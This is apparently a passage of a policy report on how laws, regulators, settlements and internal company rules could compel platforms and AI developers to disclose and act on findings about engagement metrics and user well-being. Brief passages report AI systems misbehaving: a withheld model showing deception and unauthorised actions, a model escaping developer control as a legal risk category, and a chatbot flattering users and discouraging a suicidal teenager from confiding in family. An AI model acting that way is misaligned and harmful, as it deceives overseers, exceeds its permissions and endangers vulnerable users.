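SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful AI models, and its whistleblower rules protect staff whose job is to manage serious safety risks. The rules cover reports of catastrophic risk, which must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis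 while talking to ChatGPT, but these were separate events and none involved the model doing any of these things, so the law would not protect an OpenAI researcher who blamed flattery for such crises.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced on 15 May 2025, would go further because it covers dangers to public health. An employee who knew that a chatbot was encouraging suicidal users would have a strong case for protection, but the case would be much weaker for someone who had found that a feed lowers average well-being by 0.02 standard deviations, even if hundreds of millions of people used it.

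Under the bill, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. An outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list, so the bill would not clearly have covered Korbak's communications with METR. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed the bill in a letter, and that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourages staff from coming forward. As of June 2026, the Senate had not acted on the bill since sending it to a committee.

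Even a well-protected whistleblower can disclose only what they have seen, and may choose the documents that best support their case. Outsiders need some way to ask the company for the missing context.

### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can study public data, such as posts and share counts. Since 29 October 2025, they can also apply for data that only the company holds. The detailed rules give A/B test results as an example of such data, so a researcher could request the results of a test in which a platform changed the weight of a comment.

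Article 40 covers only research on "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It does not require anyone to have broken a law or caused a catastrophe, so it suits findings about metrics better than the whistleblower laws do. But it does not automatically apply to chatbots.

Researchers apply to a national regulator. This is usually Ireland's, because many large platforms have their European headquarters there. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. It has up to 80 working days to decide, so someone who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for that decision alone.

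The best-known enforcement so far concerns public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain such data. Meta disagreed, and TikTok said the Commission's demands were in tension with EU privacy law. In December the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers.

Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold, but an outsider may not recognise an important experiment from its description. Columbia World Projects (2025), which convened more than 120 researchers, regulators and other experts with Berlin's Hertie School, discusses some practical remedies, including closer information-sharing between researchers and regulators, secondments, and demonstration projects.

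Platforms raise two main objections to this kind of access. One is privacy, which is a serious concern, as the Cambridge Analytica case showed. The consultancy got its data from an academic who had collected it through a quiz app. But companies can also use privacy as an excuse. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertisements, citing its privacy agreement with the FTC. An FTC official replied that the agreement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest. Researchers can answer many questions about a metric with only the totals for each test group, which don't identify anyone.

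The other objection is trade secrets. A Princeton team left a Facebook research programme in 2021 over a contract that barred researchers from disclosing "Confidential Information", according to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*. The team was studying how Facebook's advertising tools worked, and feared that Facebook could remove findings about them. Under Article 40, a platform that objects on these grounds has to propose another way of providing the data, and the regulator decides. The regulator can also require researchers to work in a secure environment that prevents them from copying the data out.

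In the United States, researchers' access to platform data depends largely on the companies. Hendrix and Barrett describe how Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024, a few months before the presidential election. Researchers complained that its replacement, the Content Library, could do less and was open to fewer people. Meta can also change the terms for using the library. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2026) cites a survey in which 60% of independent technology researchers said they faced significant barriers to the data they needed. The institute proposes a framework for access to public data, but public posts would not have revealed Béjar's survey or the results of Project Daisy.

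The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create a US counterpart to Article 40. Senators announced it in 2021 and reintroduced it in 2023, but Congress has not passed it. The National Science Foundation would approve research projects, platforms would have to supply the data, and the FTC would set privacy and security rules. Like Article 40, the bill would mainly let outsiders do new studies. It would not require a company to hand over a study its own staff had completed.

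### The foundation promised with Meta's settlement

When Meta settled with the states in August 2026, it announced an independent foundation for research on social media. Bracy, in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*, quotes the company as saying it will share "consented user data" with the foundation to advance research on teenagers' well-being. Scientific American also reports that the foundation will be set up.

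It is unclear whether a court could make Meta keep this promise. Bracy lists the time limits, the ban on cosmetic-surgery filters and other product changes as terms of the agreement, but attributes the promise of a foundation to Meta's statement. If the consent judgment does not contain the promise, the states cannot enforce it as part of that judgment. The announcement also leaves open who will choose the foundation's research questions.

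Relying on consent protects privacy but can distort the results. Suppose 10% of 100,000 teenagers have a serious problem with the app. If 20% of the others agree to share their data but only 10% of those with a problem do, the foundation will have data on 18,000 teenagers without a problem and 1,000 with one. The problem will appear to affect about 5% of teenagers, half the true figure. Researchers can correct for this only if they know how the two groups differ.

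The settlement's independent auditor will see more of Meta's records, but the public may not. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people who work on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

### A duty to report bad findings

Manufacturers of many physical products already have to report evidence of danger. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company generally has ten working days to investigate and must then report within 24 hours. The commission also treats the company as knowing what a careful company would have known. A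 company can report without admitting that its product is defective, and the commission usually keeps the report confidential until there is a recall or a legal case. The Act covers consumer goods such as toys and heaters, but probably not feeds or chatbots.

Drug companies have a lower threshold for reporting harm. They must report a serious and unexpected reaction to the US Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, even if they do not believe the drug caused it. The regulator publishes a database of these reports. Companies must also list many clinical trials in a public register soon after the trials begin, and generally have to submit results within a year of the main measurements.

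The register addresses a problem much like Meta's. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had publicised favourable results on the use of its antidepressant Paxil in children and concealed unfavourable ones. The company denied this but agreed in a settlement to publish summaries of its trials. If a study is on a register before anyone knows its results, the company can't later drop it without outsiders being able to notice.

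Reports of individual cases could work for chatbots, where a company may learn that someone went to hospital after a particular conversation. They would help little with a feed whose effect shows up only as a difference between averages. A law on metrics would need a statistical trigger for reporting, and a badly chosen one would send the regulator too many false alarms. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 experiments a year, each with one question about well-being, and has to report every statistically significant decline. Under the usual 5% test, about 250 experiments would show a significant decline by chance even if none of the changes did harm. If the company had to report only declines that recurred in a repeat test, the number would fall to about six.

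A hypothetical rule could require a company to report when a repeated experiment links a target to worse well-being, when a survey of at least 10,000 users finds that one in ten people in any age group had a harmful experience in the past week, or when the company learns of a death or hospital stay that may be connected with its product. Applying this rule to the documented cases would produce different results.

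| Finding | Would the company have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Instagram's slide on body image, 2019 | No. It came from a survey about the past 30 days, and fewer than 150 girls answered the key question. |
| Facebook's tests of removing downstream MSI | No. The known results concern false posts, not users' well-being. |
| Project Mercury's pilot, 2020 | No. Meta did not repeat the experiment. |
| Béjar's survey, 2021 | Yes, if seeing bullying counts as a harmful experience. Of all the users surveyed, 28.3% had witnessed it in the past week. |
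| OpenAI's testers' doubts about HH, 2025 | No. OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy. |

The rule would miss most of the important findings, partly because companies had not done the research that would trigger a report. A register would have revealed at least that Project Mercury existed. But US law exempts the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of medical devices from registration, and with a similar exemption, Meta could have left Mercury out by calling it a pilot.

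Like liability, a reporting duty can discourage research, because a company that never studies well-being has nothing to report. The drug rules limit this problem by making companies test a drug before selling it.

### Reports on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, already requires some reports from operators of companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information, and the office will publish data from them. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders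 that the companion is not human. It does not require an annual report.

California's count of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret. Referrals could rise because more users are in distress, because the software has become better at recognising distress, or because the service has grown. A referral also does not show that the rest of the conversation was safe. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline to Adam Raine while discouraging him from confiding in his family, and those conversations would have added to the count. The law does not require operators to report whether they trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings or chose a version because people came back to it more often.

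### Can a government compel these disclosures?

In the United States, companies can object that a reporting law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In 1985 the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, as long as the rule was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts have disagreed about how far that ruling extends beyond advertising.

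Two 2024 rulings against California laws show the difficulty of requiring companies to assess or report on their own services. One law made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The federal appeals court for the western states held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take a position on controversial subjects. The other law required online services to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The same court found this requirement probably unconstitutional too.

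A law that requires companies to report an existing result is easier to defend than one that requires them to write an opinion. Instagram could report the share of teenage girls in a survey who often saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, without declaring that the app harms girls. The law could also direct the report to a regulator and leave out judgements about particular kinds of speech. Companies might still argue that any official list of "harms" is controversial, and no court has ruled on a law exactly like this.

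The same report format would help with the complaint that outsiders read findings out of context, because it would include the exact question, the number of people who answered it, the size of the effect and the company's own comments. If Instagram had published its body-image slide in this format in 2019, readers would have known from the start that the "one in three" covered only girls who already had body-image problems.

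### Regulators' demands for documents

Regulators can also demand research that no law requires a company to report. The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions for a general study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent company. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they measure and monitor negative effects on children and teenagers. In doing so, it came close to asking each company what its optimisation target is and what it knows about the effects.

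Regulators investigating a company can require documents and testimony. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models. The subjects reported so far do not specifically include engagement or return rates, although documents about safety incidents might mention them.

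The FTC generally has to keep what it receives confidential, which reduces the risk to trade secrets but means the public may wait years to see it. In December 2020 it ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they used data and how their services affected children. It published its report in September 2024, mostly without attributing practices to individual companies. If an investigation leads to a lawsuit, the documents may become public sooner, but many investigations end without one.

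A regulator also needs to know roughly what to ask for. Haugen's disclosures helped with this, and a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram two months after the first articles. The senators who questioned Meta about teenage girls in 2020 had no internal documents like these to compare with its answer.

### What companies publish themselves

Voluntary publication can be the quickest route. OpenAI published its post-mortem on HH a week after releasing the update, whereas Meta's documents on Project Daisy took years to emerge. When AI companies release a new model, they also publish a system card describing its tests and known weaknesses. SB 53 now requires developers of the most powerful models to publish some of this information, but the risk assessments it covers are about catastrophes.

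A company decides what to leave out when it publishes its own findings. OpenAI's post-mortem left out HH's effect on the return rate. Meta's annotated Instagram slides gave useful context about small samples, but the company published them only after the Wall Street Journal had described them.

Companies can also take their own findings out of context. Hendrix and Barrett report that when the 2020 deactivation study's results on politics appeared in 2024, Meta said they showed "little impact on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviors". Matthew Gentzkow, who co-wrote the study, said it could not show whether social media was causing polarisation over a decade.

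Published figures on sycophancy leave similar gaps. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that sycophancy in a sample of real answers had fallen by 69% among free users compared with the latest GPT-4o, but it did not give the starting rate for that sample. A 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. With hundreds of millions of users, the difference between the two is very large.

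## What could oblige a company to act on the findings?

Publishing a finding does not force a company to change its target. Newspapers reported Instagram's research on teenagers in 2021, but Meta did not agree to hide like counts from teenagers by default until August 2026, during its trial against the states. Laws and court orders can press a company to act sooner, and a company can also bind itself with internal rules.

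### The audit in Meta's settlement

Part III of the states' settlement provides for an outside auditor to check whether Meta keeps its promises. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor. The agreement took effect on 27 August 2026, according to PPC Land, and gave the two sides 60 days to choose, until 26 October. Companies normally pay for audits required by a settlement, which can make an auditor reluctant to offend the company. Giving the states a say in the choice reduces that risk.

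The auditor can question Meta's staff, inspect its systems and read the raw data and non-privileged internal documents it needs. It sets or approves the measures that show whether Meta is complying. Meta may not punish employees for speaking to the auditor, so they have clearer protection than OpenAI's Tomek Korbak had when he spoke to METR. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a corrective plan and have the auditor approve it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding, as Bansal and Hendrix point out. The states receive confidential reports and the public gets a summary.

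Swift (2026) reports in MLex, a regulatory news service, that Meta whistleblowers consider the auditor a key but imperfect part of the deal. Swift also reports that New Mexico could not get an auditor in its own court order. According to Fortune (2026), the audit lasts five years, while Meta's payments run for ten.

This audit would probably not force Meta to act on a new finding about a ranking target. Suppose Meta's researchers discover in 2027 that ranking Reels by predicted viewing time makes teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The settlement offers teenagers an unpersonalised feed but does not limit which ranking targets Meta may use in the ordinary feed. Meta could therefore keep the target and still comply with every term. The auditor is also not allowed to investigate past events, so it could not establish why Meta rejected similar findings before the settlement.

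The auditor could, however, act on a finding about one of the agreed features. If Meta's data showed that teenagers dismissed the new scrolling prompts as often as they reportedly dismissed "Take a Break", the auditor could treat that as a weakness. It can also take any concern directly to the states' committee, which might prompt a new investigation. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one state, all the others get them within 30 days.

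Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, expects the monitoring to ensure the protections are effective. Arturo Béjar told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement needs "effectiveness obligations", with someone independent measuring the harm young people experience. Meta's time limit could work perfectly while a fifth of its youngest users still reported being bullied every week, as they did in Béjar's 2021 survey. The auditor could partly answer this criticism by repeating the survey, but only if the survey helped it judge the agreed terms.

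Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute welcomed independent checks on Meta's statements. But he said that parents cannot decide for themselves whether the platform is safe enough without seeing the confidential data, for example on how often it puts children in contact with malicious adults.

### Yearly risk assessments in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act does not depend on a settlement or on a company's past conduct. Four of its articles create a yearly cycle for the largest platforms:

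- Article 34 requires a platform to assess the serious risks that its design creates, including risks to mental well-being, every year and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The assessment has to consider how the platform ranks content.
- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Changing the ranking system is one of the measures it lists.
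- Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the platform pays for. A platform that rejects one of the auditor's recommendations has to give its reasons and explain what it will do instead.
- Article 42 requires the platform to publish the assessment and the audit, though it can remove confidential information.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover for breaking these rules.

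In principle, this law covers the hypothetical finding about Reels. If Meta's researchers linked a ranking target to a serious effect on girls' well-being, the company would have to consider the finding in its next assessment and respond to the risk. But it could argue that the effect was too small to be serious, or that a reminder to take breaks was enough.

The published assessments do little to help outsiders judge such arguments. Platforms prepared their first ones in 2023 but published them only in late 2024. The platforms generally describe their ranking systems in broad terms, without giving the weights or comparing the effects of different targets. A coalition of civil society groups that reviewed the first reports complained that they focused more on users' harmful posts than on the platforms' design, and contained too little data to show whether the companies' measures worked.

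The law has changed at least one decision about engagement. In April 2024 TikTok introduced TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok said that only adults could take part, but it suspended the rewards within days and agreed that August to withdraw them from the EU permanently. However, the programme was new and ran in only two countries, so TikTok gave up much less than it would by changing the ranking of its main feed.

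### The addictive-design cases

The Commission has since challenged the main feeds. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, describes the Commission's concern that a constant supply of new videos puts people into "autopilot mode". The Commission also said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, including how often people opened the app. Product teams usually count frequent visits as a success, so the Commission was treating something close to the return rate as possible evidence of harm.

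The European Commission said TikTok needed to change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting its ranking. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

The European Commission made similar findings about Meta on 10 July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) states that Meta "disregarded available information" about how long minors used its apps at night and how the optimisation of reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission drew on Meta's internal data and documents as well as its published assessments. If the final decision confirms this, ignoring evidence about a target will have contributed to a company's breach of the law, even if the company never misled anyone about it.

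The Commission also wants Meta to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", which directly concerns the optimisation target. But the press release doesn't define the phrase, so Meta could cut the weight of a comment from 10 to 9 and truthfully say it had complied. A usable order would have to specify an outcome, such as a reduction in late-night use by minors, or limit how much predicted engagement could contribute to a post's score.

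Meta disagreed with the findings and said they did not accurately account for the "significant steps" it had taken to protect teenagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). *Press-Release Governance* (2026), published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, calls the basis of the Commission's legal argument "contestable". The law's operative articles do not mention addictive design, although its preamble refers to interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, said the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to "design a less 'attractive' app". In his view, the TikTok case will largely determine how broadly the Commission can enforce the law.

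On 6 November the European Commission added a preliminary finding about TikTok's main feed. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, connects this with Amnesty International research in which test accounts that began with a few sad videos saw some about suicidal thoughts within an hour. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

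As of mid-November 2026, all these findings were still preliminary. The Commission had taken almost 26 months to reach its July finding on Meta, and both companies could still reply before it decided whether to fine them. Dittmer blames the law's slowness partly on its reliance on platforms' own reports, which leaves regulators to prove that a company has broken unclear standards. She proposes binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet. The EU could introduce such standards through its proposed Kids Act and Digital Fairness Act.

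The maximum fine for Meta, six per cent of its 2025 revenue, is about $12 billion, as much as the guaranteed part of its settlement with the states. Suppose a target adds 1% to Meta's European revenue, and Europe provides a quarter of the company's total. The target would earn about $1.5 billion over a three-year investigation, so a company that considered only money should give it up if it saw more than about a 12% chance of the maximum fine. But the Commission rarely needs to go near the maximum. In 2025 it fined X only €120 million, for other breaches, and the target would still be profitable even if a fine of that size were certain.

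### Duties of care

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to protect people from foreseeable harm, but the law doesn't have to specify every step in advance. The UK's Online Safety Act applies this idea to illegal content and, since July 2025, to content harmful to children. Companies must assess and reduce the risks, and they must also carry out an assessment before making a significant change to a service. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act's criminal penalties for senior managers mainly concern withheld information.

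Under Ofcom's codes of practice, services that children use and that carry a significant risk should keep posts encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. Some services that A/B test changes to their ranking also have to collect safety metrics during the tests, to see whether a change would expose people to more illegal content. This requirement covers only illegal content, and it does not set a limit above which a company has to abandon the change.

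The Act mainly regulates kinds of content, which leaves gaps. Instagram's researchers found in 2021 that ordinary posts about fashion, beauty and relationships were associated with girls feeling worse. Ofcom's guidance covers posts that shame people for their bodies, but most fashion photographs don't do that. The children's risk assessment has to consider features such as autoplay that affect how much children use a service, but only for their effect on the risk from harmful content.

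Safety campaigners also object that a company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as complying with the relevant duties. It could know of a harm that the codes do not address and still be safe from a fine. Companies can therefore tell in advance what the law requires, but their own research matters less than Ofcom's codes. Other critics argue that the Act leads platforms to remove lawful speech and makes adults hand over personal information to prove their age.

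The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a duty less tied to particular posts. Under the 2025 Senate version, a platform would have to take reasonable care in designing its features to prevent listed harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. The duty would apply where a reasonable person would agree that the harm was foreseeable and the feature contributed to it. The FTC would enforce it, and large platforms would have to publish a yearly report based on an independent audit.

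As in negligence cases, internal research would help to show that a harm was foreseeable, which could discourage companies from doing such research. But the bill covers depression and anxiety only where the symptoms are clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use, so many findings, such as a small fall in average well-being, would not count.

The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it. A House version introduced in December 2025 left out the duty of care and instead required reasonable policies against a narrower set of harms. The bill is still a proposal, and Dittmer describes "years of political deadlock" in Congress.

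Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, argue that platforms would protect themselves by hiding lawful material on subjects such as sexuality and mental health. The bill's supporters reply that it regulates design and lets minors search for whatever they want. The objection is stronger for rules on ranking than for rules on notifications, because a company told to reduce eating disorders would probably start by deciding which posts cause them, while it could limit notifications at night without making that judgement.

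Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) raises the problem that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". A duty covering every large platform would also ease this problem.

### Guardrails with a veto

A company can act faster than any regulator if its own rules stop a harmful change before launch. A guardrail metric does this when nobody on the product team can override it. How well it works depends on whether the team must show that a change is safe or someone else must show that it is harmful.

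Suppose a change lowers well-being by 0.02 standard deviations and the company surveys 10,000 people in each of two test groups. A rule that blocks changes only when the survey shows a statistically significant decline would stop this one about 29% of the time. A rule that approves changes only when the survey excludes a decline that large would let it through about 5% of the time.

With so few surveys, the second rule would also block about 59% of the changes that do no harm. With 40,000 people in each group, that share falls to about 12%. A company could not run surveys this large for each of its 10,000 yearly experiments, but it could for the few that alter a main target or a feature aimed at teenagers. Lawmakers who want companies to prove that their designs are safe face the same choice. Unless they also require large enough studies, their rule will block good changes along with bad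 ones.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that an internal veto can work. The company had promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, and it withheld the model over deception and unauthorised actions. But in the cases involving well-being or misinformation, the recorded guardrails mostly protected the business, including Facebook's for MSI and TikTok's for teenagers' screen time.

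### Written reasons and independent safety staff

Another rule would let executives override a finding but make them write down why. They would record whether they disputed or accepted the evidence, what they expected to lose by acting, and when they would revisit the question. For cosmetic-surgery filters, this requirement might have prompted Meta to run the missing test. No company in the documented cases is known to have had such a rule for findings about well-being, so there is no direct evidence that it changes decisions. Company lawyers might also oppose it, since jurors can punish a company for a written trade-off.

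Meta has experience with a similar system for privacy. The FTC's 2019 order required the company to review the privacy risks of new or changed products before launch and to document its decisions. It also created an independent privacy committee of the board, and the company cannot remove its compliance officers without the committee's approval. Zuckerberg has to certify regularly that the company is complying, and a false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties. An executive can still launch a risky product under this order, but doing so leaves a record that an outside assessor can inspect.

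Such reviews can become routine. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for privacy and other harms, and former employees worried that product teams would approve their own work. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. The software might not flag a change to feed weights as risky, since such a change may alter just one number.

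Staff who report directly to the board can bypass a chief executive who doesn't want bad news. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to have compliance officers who are independent of product teams, and the head of compliance must report to the company's top management body. The head can warn that body about the risks covered by the yearly assessment and can't be removed without its approval. This protection is limited at Meta because Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who sits on the board.

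OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, can halt the release of a model. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments that the committee would keep this power after the company's restructuring, so OpenAI cannot quietly drop what would otherwise be an internal rule. But the committee may not consider a slightly flattering chatbot a safety or security matter.

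### Replacing the target

With a veto, a company's teams are still trying to raise the same metric. Replacing that metric removes some of the conflict, because a team that reduces harm may then also be meeting its goal. The usual replacement proposed is people's considered judgement, meaning what they say about a post or a visit when asked to think about it.

YouTube explained in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued" watch time. Because few people answer, a model predicts everyone else's ratings. In an invented example, a viewer would probably watch a scandal video for ten minutes, with a 40% chance of rating it highly, and a cookery lesson for six minutes, with an 80% chance. The scandal video is ahead on ordinary watch time, but multiplying each time by the chance of a high rating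 puts the cookery lesson ahead, by 4.8 minutes to 4.

Facebook tried a similar approach in 2020. According to the New York Times, the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a wide reach were more likely to be rated bad. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and rank them lower. Users saw fewer of these posts but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the bad posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits, and the company approved it.

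Facebook added the survey measure to its ranking formula, but every change still had to pass the test of whether users kept returning to the app. Facebook went further when it later relied less on predicted comments to rank political posts, though this affected a small part of the feed.

Users' stated preferences also have weaknesses. People may answer to sound respectable, and few will consider how a post affects a stranger it insults. Ranking by stated preferences may also show people more of what they already believe, a possible side effect in Milli and colleagues' Twitter study. Chatbot users could sincerely approve of flattering advice until it goes wrong, so a useful survey would have to ask them again weeks later.

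### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | What triggers it | Who decides | Sanction | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit in Meta's settlement | A material weakness in carrying out the agreed terms | The auditor, and a court if the states seek enforcement | A corrective plan, or court enforcement | A summary |
| Digital Services Act | A serious risk, reviewed yearly and before critical changes | The European Commission | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Edited assessments and audits |
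| UK Online Safety Act | A risk from illegal content or content harmful to children | Ofcom | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Ofcom's decisions, and summaries of some assessments |
| Kids Online Safety Act (proposed) | A listed, foreseeable harm to which a design feature contributes | The FTC and the courts | Civil penalties and court orders | A yearly report based on an audit |
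| Guardrail with a veto | A measured loss beyond a set limit | Whoever controls the launch review | The change does not launch | Usually nothing |
| Written override | A decision to reject a finding | Executives | None, unless an outside order requires the record | Usually nothing |
| Safety staff reporting to the board | A warning from staff | Directors | A delayed or cancelled launch | Usually nothing |
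| Target based on users' judgements | Nothing, since it applies to every ranking decision | Executives | None | Whatever the company publishes |

Internal rules can stop a change within the two weeks of an ordinary A/B test, but the executives who made them can usually suspend them. The Commission's decisions are much harder for a company to ignore, but it took about two years to get from opening its case against Meta to a preliminary finding. The FTC's privacy order combines the two approaches by making an internal review legally binding. No regulator has yet imposed a similar order for ranking, but one could require Meta to test how any major change of target affects teenagers and to explain to a regulator why it launched a change despite a bad result.
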